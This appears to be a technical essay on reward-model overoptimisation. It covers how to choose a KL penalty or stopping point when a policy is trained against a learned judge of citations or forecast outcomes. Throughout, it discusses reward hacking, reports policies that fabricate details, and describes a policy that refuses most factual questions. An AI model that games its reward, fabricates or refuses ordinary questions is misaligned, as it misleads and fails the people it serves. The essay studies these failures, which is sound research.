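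Random errors in the labels can produce such a judge. Zhu and colleagues describe three outputs with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The training data compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the standard model of noisy preferences, that one comparison comes out wrong with probability 0.27. If it does, the best-fitting judge rates the third output infinitely far above the first, and an unanchored policy converges to the third output, whose true reward is 0.

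A real judge would give a finite score. Suppose it scores the three outputs 1, 0 and R, and the reference model produces them equally often. The true reward rises at first only if R is below 2. Above that, the first output scores below the policy's average from the start, so every step of training lowers the true reward and the best KL distance is zero.

The earlier conclusion that random label errors merely weaken the reward holds when each label scores an output that the policy has just produced. But if a judge is first trained on the labels, random errors in areas with few labels become consistent errors in its scores, which the policy can learn to exploit. For a citation judge, this risk is greatest in small or new fields, where its only evidence may be a few papers that were highly cited by chance.

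Zhu and colleagues reduce overoptimisation by adjusting the labels as the judge trains. After each pass over the data, they mix every label with the judge's predicted probability, which moves the labels for rarely compared outputs towards a tie. They tested this on a 125-million-parameter policy with judges of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, and treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary judges, but kept rising with judges trained on the adjusted labels. They attribute overoptimisation to sparse comparisons but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

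### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Locating a peak takes many true scores, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

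They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* involves no training. It draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which corresponds to a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, and no KL penalty. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, they found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

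best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and b describes how fast the gains shrink. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues suggest that random error lowers a, while b mostly reflects the proxy's errors on outputs unlike its training data.

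The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve has weaker support. They checked it by fitting the early part of each run and extrapolating to the rest, but they had already seen full runs when they chose its shape. The curve is also wrong close to the reference model, where its slope is infinite, but an alternative with a finite slope extrapolated much worse.

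Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew and a hardly changed, so true outcomes peaked at a greater KL distance with larger proxies. More training data also helped, though a and b showed no clear trend with dataset size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over a small dataset made no difference.

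I wouldn't treat 2,000 as a general minimum.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained proxies from a much newer model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, on only 3,000 comparisons. The proxies averaged 79.5% accuracy, but the comparisons had clean labels. A team with noisy outcomes would need more comparisons.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. If this holds more generally, a developer could find the peak on a small model and use that KL distance for a large one, but the comparison covered only two policy sizes from one family.

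The choice of method mattered much more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak and to pass it. Some of the changes reinforcement learning makes add distance without affecting the reward, whereas best-of-n only selects among outputs the reference model already produces. The KL distance at which best-of-n peaks therefore can't be used as a limit for reinforcement learning.

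Gao and colleagues trained with several KL penalties and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger coefficient β made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, but didn't improve the gold reward at that distance. It did raise the proxy reward there, which widened the gap between the two rewards. If this holds generally, a developer needs to know only the KL distance at which the gold reward peaks, and can enforce it with either β or a stopping rule. But Gao and colleagues saw signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, which restrains drift even without a penalty.

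The gold reward in these experiments is immediate, exact and produced by a model much like the proxies. Citations and resolved events have none of these properties. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do.

### Calculating the peak and its error

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. Setting it to zero gives

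d* = a / (2b)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

The peak KL is d* squared in both cases. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients but don't list their values, so the table uses a = 1 and illustrative values of b.

| b | Peak KL, best-of-n (nats) | Peak KL, reinforcement learning (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 106 |
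| 0.27 | 3.4 | 223 |

A 10% error in b changes the peak KL for best-of-n by about a fifth. For reinforcement learning, it roughly doubles or halves the peak KL, because b is inside an exponential. Each 1% error in b then moves the peak KL by about 2a/b percent, which is 6.7% near b = 0.30. Better judges have a smaller b, so their peaks occur at a higher KL and are harder to predict.

Extrapolating from early measurements can easily produce an error of this size. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.30, and a developer measures the true reward at 1 nat and 25 nats, where the correct values are 1.00 and 2.59. The fitted curve peaks at 155 nats if the second measurement is 5% too high, and at 76 nats if it is 5% too low. The measurements cover only a quarter of the distance to the true peak, so the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them.

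The error is proportionally smaller in the quantities a developer controls, training steps and β. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so going to 223 nats instead of 106 takes about 45% more steps. The bell-curve formula gives a β of 0.047s instead of 0.069s. How much true reward the developer loses by missing the peak depends on how flat the curve is near the top.

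These calculations include only errors in the fit. Gao and colleagues give no error range for the peaks, and a new judge, policy or training method changes the coefficients. For a reinforcement-learning run that hasn't reached its peak, the predicted KL distance of the peak is therefore accurate to within a factor of two at best.

Retraining the judge during the run should move the peak outwards. If a developer trains a new judge at each of k equal stages, Gao and colleagues derive a gold reward of

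d × (a − b log d + b log k)

Training in k stages, with a newly trained judge for each, puts the peak k times further out in d, and therefore k² times further out in KL. Two stages would move the illustrative peak from 106 nats to 425. This assumes that a and b are the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the stages become very short. Each extra stage also adds months for a team that needs new outcomes to train each judge.

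### Equal accuracy, different overoptimisation

Before training, developers usually know the judge's held-out accuracy. In the bell-curve model this is enough to calculate how much of the proxy gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, wrote the relationship as an integral and solved it numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

real share of the proxy gain = sin²( π × (accuracy − ½) )

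At 60% accuracy on random pairs, about 10% of the gain is real. The share rises to 35% at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. The formula doesn't apply to the 80.9% that Tong and colleagues reported for their citation judge, because their test pairs had large gaps in citations.

Wen and colleagues then tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by reversing a different fraction of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they calculated the ratio of the true reward gained by optimizing the proxy to the gain from optimizing the true reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

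Accuracy therefore helps to choose between proxies, but it didn't determine whether the true reward would fall. When the true reward came from a model trained on unreversed labels, it hardly fell under best-of-n with any proxy. When it came from a model trained with 15% of the labels reversed, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy. Replacing accuracy with the correlation between proxy and true scores over five outputs per prompt helped only slightly. For PPO, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the results, compared with 0.64 for a two-output accuracy test.

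Wang and colleagues found that policies trained against two equally accurate proxies failed in different ways. They trained one proxy from Qwen3 and another from Llama 3.2, both 79.8% accurate on the same held-out data, then trained policies against each with β = 0.005. When asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and similar things, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% for the two starting models. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% for the starting models, and usually told the reader how to look up the answer instead.

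The true reward, an average of two larger reward models, mostly levelled off in these runs. In one, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat. Across the main runs, it fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty of 0.001 did give a larger drop (0.067) than penalties of 0.01 and 0.05 (at most 0.007). But each of those penalties was tested in only one run, and 0.067 is within the range of the main results. The bell-curve formula would allow thousands of nats of drift at β = 0.005, so the limit of 600 steps may explain the plateau just as well.

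The choice of test pairs can matter more than the accuracy figure. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They fitted the best-of-n curve up to n = 1,024, a KL distance of 5.93 nats, and measured overoptimisation as the area between the proxy and true curves divided by the area under the true curve. Then they checked how well 16 kinds of accuracy test explained the differences between the models.

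For one policy, a test that paired human-written solutions with wrong answers from GPT-4 explained 3% of the variation, while a test with three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models explained 94%. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a judge could score well on the first test by selecting answers based on length or style. The 94% is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best result from 16 designs compared on only 14 models.

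Even the best test predicts the size of the gap between the curves, not the location of the peak. Measuring the gap directly took over 500,000 model outputs for each reward model, each output with an immediate true score. A team with late outcomes can't do that, but it can improve its accuracy test by using winners and losers that come from many sources and look alike apart from their outcomes. Tong and colleagues did some of this by matching papers on field and date.

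### Accuracy on the outputs that training will favour

The three-idea example suggests testing a judge on outputs like those the policy will write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, did this for the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training prompts that came with the policy's own outputs rather than outputs from other models. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave all outputs similar scores.

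| Share of prompts with the policy's own outputs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

*Reward variance* measures how much rewards differ among the outputs that the policy is likely to write. The policy learns from these differences, so it learns slowly from a judge that gives all of these outputs similar scores, even if the judge ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved that as the variance falls, the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance.

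After one pass of training, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy correlated with it at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 on other models' outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models. One was perfectly accurate but gave different outputs similar scores, which helps explain why accuracy looks harmful.

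Variance predicts how fast the policy improves, but not how far it can safely go. A policy trained against a high-variance judge with poor accuracy would simply reach its peak sooner. The two accuracy columns are more useful for predicting reward hacking, in which the policy raises its proxy reward without improving the true one. The reward model trained only on other models' outputs had the highest accuracy of the five on such outputs and the lowest on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern tended to cause reward hacking.

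Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own outputs. Doing so raised the rank correlation between accuracy and results only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The difference from Razin and colleagues' findings may come from how the two groups made their reward models. Wen and colleagues varied only the share of reversed labels, which would weaken a reward model on all kinds of output, whereas Razin and colleagues varied which outputs the reward model learned from. A judge trained on published papers and then used on a model's proposals is closer to the second case.

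Both groups sampled from the policy before training, but the peak depends on the judge's accuracy after the policy has moved. Wen and colleagues also found that, for PPO, accuracy predicted the results best when the better output in each test pair ranked near the top by true reward and the worse one in the middle. As a similar test and a partial substitute for measuring accuracy after training, a team with a citation judge could take only the past papers that the judge scores highest and check whether it still ranks them correctly by citations. If its accuracy among those papers is close to 50%, strong optimisation is likely to gain little. But the test can't cover kinds of proposal that nobody has published.

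### How much distance the training data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a KL distance from M, the number of comparisons the judge is based on. In its model, each output's true reward is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of outputs are suitable answers to any given prompt.

Two limits apply. First, a policy at KL distance K can't gain more than σ√(2K), which is the earlier bell-curve formula with a perfect judge. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other output, so the best possible policy picks the best of those 2pM. The largest of N draws from a bell curve averages about σ√(2 log N), so the gain is at most roughly

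σ × √( 2 × min(K, log(pM)) )

Moving further than log(pM) nats can't add anything. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a judge that achieve the same formula with log(p√M) in place of log(pM). The square root appears because m outputs form about m²/2 pairs to compare.

The two versions of the theory give distances of 13.5 and 6.7 nats for the 720,341 pairs that Tong and colleagues used, if p, a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, is 1. If p is 0.01, they give 8.9 and 2.1 nats. So even if the developer knows p, the two distances differ by at least a factor of two. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats to the larger distance and about half that to the smaller.

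Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that the formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation and still fits when the labels are noisy. This is encouraging for noisy outcomes, but in the theory noise can still lower a judge's guaranteed gain.

The result has weaknesses as a way to set β. The formula levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves fall, so it shows where moving further from the reference model stops helping but not where it starts to do harm. In the model, a judge can lack information about an output but can't systematically favor a bad kind of output, which is the main worry with a citation judge. The experiments also used best-of-n and a method that reweights outputs from the reference model. Reinforcement learning uses far more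 KL for the same gain, so 13.5 nats is not a sensible limit for a reinforcement-learning run.

A similar calculation works more directly for robots. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) considers a planner that samples possible movements and weights them by a learned reward, with a temperature that plays the same role as β. The paper derives both a threshold for not searching at all and a temperature that the planner can check from its own weights. The planner applies its weights exactly, so it avoids the gap between the target policy and the one that training reaches.

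### The policy and the training method move the peak too

Gao and colleagues found similar peaks for two policy sizes, but this may not be typical. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia policies with a bonus for varied output instead of a penalty tied to a reference model. The policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while the one with 2.8 billion overoptimised severely at similar KL distances. A developer who tested only the smallest and largest models and interpolated would have missed the problem. Ordinary training with a KL penalty was stable even at a learning rate ten times the highest used for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, so the failure may be specific to training without a reference model.

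The policy also mattered in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. By the end of training, 41% and 43% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in true reward for the Qwen policies, compared with 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. Changing the proxy but not the policy moved this share by only 2 to 5 percentage points, so a test of the judge alone would have missed most of the difference between the Qwen and Llama policies.

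Sometimes true outcomes have no useful peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO for 476 steps. Its accuracy on 84 held-out cases was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. Chance could explain part of this 14-case drop, but the decline continued. On a larger set of 320 examples, the finished model was 43 percentage points less accurate than before training. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve always starts with a rise, so a developer who fits it to such a run assumes an initial gain that may not exist.

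The logged KL distance at step 45 was about 0.007. If this is an average per token, as GRPO software commonly records it, an answer of 200 tokens was about 1.5 nats from the reference model. Gao and colleagues measure distance over whole outputs, so a team that compares a predicted peak of 100 nats with a per-token log will underestimate how far its model has moved by a factor of about 200 for answers of that length, and will overestimate how much further it can go.

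## Calibration runs on small models and past outcomes

A fitted curve predicts the peak KL only to within a factor of two, so a team that wants a better estimate has to measure true outcomes at several KL distances. It can avoid waiting for new outcomes with a *calibration run*, a cheap training run on a small model or on past data for which the team already knows the true outcomes. The team finds the KL distance at which those outcomes were best, then aims for that distance in the full run. Each study below tests only part of this procedure.

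### Replaying a past period

Suppose a team wants to train a forecaster on questions that haven't resolved yet. It has no outcomes to use as a reward, so it trains a judge to predict how well each forecast will score. To set the anchor, the team goes back to a time when questions that have now resolved were still open:

1. Choose a past date, and a small model whose training data ends before it.
2. Train the judge using only outcomes and documents from before that date.
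3. Train the small policy against the judge at several values of β, saving checkpoints along the way. Record each checkpoint's KL distance over whole outputs.
4. Score every checkpoint on questions that were open on the chosen date and have since resolved.
5. Plot the average true outcome against KL distance and fit a curve, such as Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning.
6. Take the KL distance at the top of the curve as the target for the full run, and enforce it with β or a stopping rule.

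The weakest KL penalty in step 3 should be weak enough to make the model visibly worse. Measuring on both sides of the peak avoids the extrapolation that makes early predictions unreliable, and the only downside of overoptimising a small model that nobody will use is the computing time.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for the company's fine-tuning service, splits 869 prediction-market events by date, with a cutoff of 20 October 2025. It trains on the 613 events that closed before the cutoff, validates on the 207 that first appeared on or after it, and drops the other 49 because they were open across it. An event can include many yes-or-no questions, which all stay on the same side of the split. The policy trains directly on outcomes, with no judge. The listed settings don't include a KL coefficient, so the recipe doesn't address the choice of anchor.

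Its results also show why step 5 fits a curve instead of picking the best checkpoint. The validation score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. For Qwen3.8-27B it rose from 0.800 before training to 0.826 after 64 steps, fell to 0.807 after 96, and reached its highest value, 0.829, after 128. The drop at step 96 would have looked like overoptimisation to a team that had no later results.

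### One trained model instead of a sweep

Step 3 requires a separate training run for each β. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe a way to approximate many of these runs from a single trained model. The exact solution reweights the reference model's outputs by exp(r/β). Raising that factor to a power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the factor for a coefficient of β/λ. The policy for the new coefficient is therefore

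p₀(y) × [ p_β(y) / p₀(y) ]^λ

divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward has dropped out, so anyone who has the two models can calculate the result. In the earlier table of three ideas, applying this to the policy at β = 1 with λ = 2 gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, exactly the policy at β = 0.5.

A language model has far too many possible outputs for this calculation, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. Both models compute a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and the program samples from

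λ × trained model's logits + (1 − λ) × reference model's logits

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Values above 1 extrapolate to a weaker KL penalty than the one used in training. The method is approximate because it adjusts each token without accounting for how the rest of the output could continue.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a T5-Large model at β = 0.1, simulated coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained the model at the same coefficients for comparison. They then used PaLM 2, a larger language model, to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The simulated and retrained models had similar win rates, and in both sets some coefficients below 0.1 worked better than 0.1. The researchers also measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the summary that people preferred.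 On this measure, the simulated and retrained models diverged as λ rose above 1.

In a simpler experiment, which is closer to the problem of finding a peak, Liu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for writing summaries of a certain length. As the KL penalty weakened, the length reward rose and PaLM 2's ratings of the summaries fell. This happened in both the simulated and the retrained models, so the simulation reproduced a case of overoptimisation.

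Extrapolation is less reliable than interpolation, so a team should train one policy at the smallest KL coefficient it wants to consider and simulate larger coefficients with λ between 0 and 1. It should place each simulated policy on the curve by its measured KL distance rather than its nominal coefficient. If training stopped well short of the exact solution, as it must at β = 0.001 on a GRPO scale, λ = 0.5 doesn't give the policy that training at β = 0.002 would have produced.

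Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulation to find promising coefficients and retraining only at those. Although this reduces the number of training runs, each simulated policy still needs true scores, which are already available for resolved questions but not for new research ideas.

### Leaks from after the chosen date

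If the small model's training data includes news from after the chosen date, that news may reveal some of the outcomes. Reinforcement learning can then raise the model's score by training it to recall them. That improvement may continue as KL distance grows, but it won't occur on questions that are still open. The score in the replay would therefore peak at too large a KL distance, and the team would set the KL coefficient too low.

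Thinking Machines recommends choosing a model whose knowledge ends before the questions begin, but a model's cutoff can be hard to confirm. The early-2025 cutoff given for Qwen3.8 comes from the model's own answers, and the model's publisher hasn't verified it. A team can test a claimed cutoff by asking the model about events on either side of it without supplying any news. A forecaster that searches for information also needs a dated archive, like the one Ye and colleagues used.

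The judge can leak information from after the chosen date too. Suppose that date is January 2024, and the team trains a citation judge on earlier papers but uses citation counts downloaded in 2026. Those counts include two years of later citations, so the judge learns which topics were about to become popular. It will look more accurate than any judge the team could have built in January 2024, and its peak will again come too late. Testing on later papers, such as Tong and colleagues' pairs from 2025, doesn't prevent this if the training labels include citations from the test period.

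To remove these leaks, the team must use an old model. If citations take eighteen months to become informative, the small model's training data must end at least eighteen months ago. The full run will use a newer model, possibly with a different architecture and writing style, so a peak found on the old model may not apply to the new one.

The developers can also cause leakage. Each time they change a setting after seeing the replay's results, they fit their choices a little more closely to what happened in that period. They can check for this by holding out a later period and scoring only the final choice on it.

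### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Suppose two policies trained at different values of β forecast the same questions. Subtracting one policy's Brier score from the other's on each question removes some of the luck, because both policies face the same outcomes. If these paired differences have standard deviation σ, the number of independent questions needed to detect an average difference δ is

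n = [ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ ]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, n is about 3,100.

A difference of 0.01 is worth detecting. It is the average advantage of a forecaster that reports exactly the right probabilities over one that is always 10 percentage points off. The value of σ depends on how much the two policies disagree. If their forecasts for an event with probability π are p and p′, chance in the outcome gives the paired difference a standard deviation of

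2 × |p − p′| × √( π(1 − π) )

which is never more than the gap between the forecasts. A σ of 0.2 therefore describes policies that differ by about 20 points on evenly balanced questions. Policies from neighbouring values of β may be closer. If they differ by 10 points, σ is 0.1 and about 800 questions are enough.

Current test sets are much smaller. Thinking Machines has 207 validation events, Ye and colleagues used 230 events, and Turtel and colleagues used 293 questions in *Future-as-Label*. With σ = 0.2 and 200 to 300 independent questions, the smallest difference a team can expect to detect is 0.03 to 0.04. Test sets of this size are large enough to detect the 0.068 improvement from training in *Future-as-Label*, but not to choose between similar anchors.

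The same assumptions explain the dip in the Qwen scores. Thinking Machines limits validation to 256 questions, so the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard error of 0.0125. The fall of 0.019 between steps 64 and 96 is about one and a half standard errors. Even if all nine checkpoints were equally good, the one picked as best would appear about 0.013 better than their average by chance.

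A team that tests five values of β and compares every pair makes ten comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the team must use a stricter threshold for each comparison, which raises the number of questions needed from 3,100 to about 5,300. Fitting one curve to all the results uses the data more efficiently, but only if the curve has roughly the right shape.

Forecasting the same event on several dates doesn't solve the shortage, because one lucky or unlucky result affects all of that event's forecasts. When each event has m forecasts whose paired differences have correlation ρ, N forecasts carry about as much information as

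N / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

independent ones. If ρ were 0.8, a test set the size of Ye and colleagues' training data, with 3,965 forecasts of 1,028 events, would be worth about 1,200 independent questions.

Different questions about one event can be just as closely linked. Thinking Machines gets three questions from a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, one for each team's victory and one for a draw, and a yes to one means a no to the other two. To get accurate error bars, researchers should resample whole events instead of individual questions.

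### Questions that resolve in days, and a model in place of the truth

A team can avoid using old models, and prevent most leaks, by testing on questions that will resolve within a few days. It trains the current model, records the forecasts from every checkpoint, and waits for the outcomes. If it can collect 100 independent questions a day, it will have 3,100 in a 31-day month.

The weakness is that the questions differ from the ones the team cares about. In the football example, the forecast date is only 33 hours before the market closes, even though Thinking Machines uses the earliest snapshot of each market. A judge may recognise good reasoning about tomorrow's match but be misled by a fluent argument about next year's election. The peak for short questions would then come later than the peak for long ones. (Questions that resolve early can also be unrepresentative of their own group,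 a problem for the section on adjusting the anchor.)

Another substitute is a large model that stands in for the truth, like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It can label many outputs, including new research ideas, so the measured curve will be smooth. But it won't reveal errors that it shares with the judge. If both overrate confident writing, the gold score will keep rising after the true outcome has started to fall. A judge trained on the gold model's clean labels will also be better than one trained on real outcomes, unless the team deliberately corrupts some of the labels.

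Replayed outcomes are the best of the three for locating the peak, because they are real and can have the right horizon. A gold model is more useful for questions that need thousands of labels, such as how the peak moves when the policy gets larger or the training method changes. Short-horizon questions work best as an early warning. If a newly trained model forecasts this week's events worse than its reference model did, the team has good reason to stop before any long-range outcome arrives.

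### What carries over to the full run

Gao and colleagues found nearly the same peak KL for two policy sizes, and this is still the main evidence that a small model can locate the peak for a large one. Recent work on transferring training settings from small runs to large ones mostly concerns settings other than the KL coefficient.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, searched for good GRPO settings mainly on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then used the best settings to train models from the same families with 7 to 14 billion. The search covered six settings, including the KL coefficient β, which ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005. On grade-school mathematics, an average trial took 0.59 hours, compared with 8.8 hours in a search that trained only the 7-billion-parameter model. After a 48-hour search, the large model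 answered 88.2% of the problems correctly, compared with 83.5% with the default settings.

Chen and colleagues trained small and large models on five random combinations of settings to check whether the combinations ranked in the same order on both. The rank correlation was 0.90, which for five items means the two orders differed only by one swap of neighbours. Random orders would agree at least this well about 4% of the time (5 in 120), so the result is suggestive but not strong.

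The correlation is also weak evidence about β because all six settings varied together. When Chen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the learning rate had the largest effect and β had almost none. They conclude that the KL coefficient transfers better than more influential settings do, but a setting that hardly matters on the small model will transfer easily whatever its value. A program can check the answers in all four of their tasks, so the reward was the true outcome and the anchor did not have to limit the effect of a judge's errors. The learning rate transferred less well, because rates above 0.000005 could look promising on the small model but make the large one overfit. This matters for the anchor because the learning rate also affects how far the policy moves.

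*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) predicts the best learning rate for a whole model from runs that train only some of its layers, and leaves other settings to future work. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) covers the initial training of language models. In its experiments, learning rates found on very small models worked almost as well on larger ones, but did not carry over to longer training at a fixed batch size. Settings chosen in a short calibration run may also fail to carry over to a longer run.

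*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against using one β for every task, or even throughout one run. In this system, a language model examines the training curves, chooses a checkpoint and proposes new settings for the next phase. On four scientific and musical tasks, the best sequences had 13 phase changes, and β changed in 12 of them. It both rose and fell during three of the four tasks.

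This shows that the language model often chose to adjust β, but not that each adjustment helped. The model usually changed several settings at once. On the music task, for example, it doubled β to 0.002 in one phase, lowered the learning rate and altered several other settings, and accuracy on the validation questions fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. In the next phase it reversed most of those changes, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. It then raised β back to 0.002 and allowed longer responses, and accuracy reached 87.0%. We can't tell how much β contributed to any of these changes in accuracy.

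Fang and colleagues also applied the complete music schedule to the other three tasks. It scored 58.3% on one, compared with 58.5% for a new search, and 41.3% on another, compared with 40.5%. On the third, a biomedical paper search task, it scored 36.2%, below both the new search (42.6%) and fixed standard settings (39.0%). The search procedure improved models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that values found on a small model suit a large one.

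None of these papers tests whether the peak KL for a learned judge is the same in a small run and a large one. A team that relies on Gao and colleagues' result should therefore keep everything except model size as similar as possible between the two runs, including the training method and the horizon of the questions.

Differences in output length are harder to correct for. With the settings that Thinking Machines recommends, Qwen3.8 writes about 600 tokens per forecast and GLM-5.3 about 100, so an average KL of 0.01 nats per token would put the first model 6 nats from its reference and the second 1 nat. A team could carry over the KL per output, which limits the model that writes more to smaller changes per token, or the KL per token, which lets that model move further in total. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't show which is right, because both of their policies did the same task.

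The reward's scale affects β but not the target distance. In the earlier formula, β = s / √(2 × KL), s is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. If s is 0.2 in the calibration run and the peak is at 8 nats, β is 0.05. If s is 0.3 in the full run, the same distance requires β = 0.075. The team should still monitor KL and stop at the target.

The judge will usually change as well. The replay's judge is trained on older and scarcer data, while the full run's judge can also be trained on everything collected since, so its peak probably comes later. A KL coefficient chosen in the replay would then be too high, which is safer than one that is too low.

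### Research ideas have no record to replay

A replay works for forecasts because the outcome doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so any probability a new policy gives for an old question can be scored at once. A research idea or a decision has an outcome only if somebody acted on it, and nobody has yet acted on a new policy's ideas. The record also leaves out most failures, because researchers rarely publish them.

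We can still use past papers to test the judge, but not to test the policy's own ideas. A low KL coefficient allows the ideas that differ most from those papers.

Reweighting past outcomes helps only at small KL distances. If a team had carried out a random sample of the reference model's ideas and recorded the outcomes, it could estimate a new policy's average outcome by giving more weight to ideas that the policy writes more often than the reference model does. But at a KL distance of K nats, an idea typical of the policy is roughly e^K times rarer under the reference model. The team would need about 20 recorded outcomes to find one such idea at 3 nats, and about 3,000 at 8 nats.

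Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, use researchers' stated plans instead of waiting for outcomes. They note that citations arrive years late, which makes it hard to build tests free of later information, and that citations partly reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories. They paired directions recommended for future work in 19 recent machine-learning papers with plausible directions from similar papers. Eight language models consistently chose the recommended direction in 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

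This test measures agreement with the authors, whose choices Trehan and Chopra explicitly decline to treat as correct. It would also be a poor reward, because a policy could beat all eight models just by choosing the option more similar to the description of the paper, which was the authors' direction in 80% of the pairs.

The alternative is to carry out some of the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other experts had given the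 ideas before anyone tried them.

| | Before execution | After execution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

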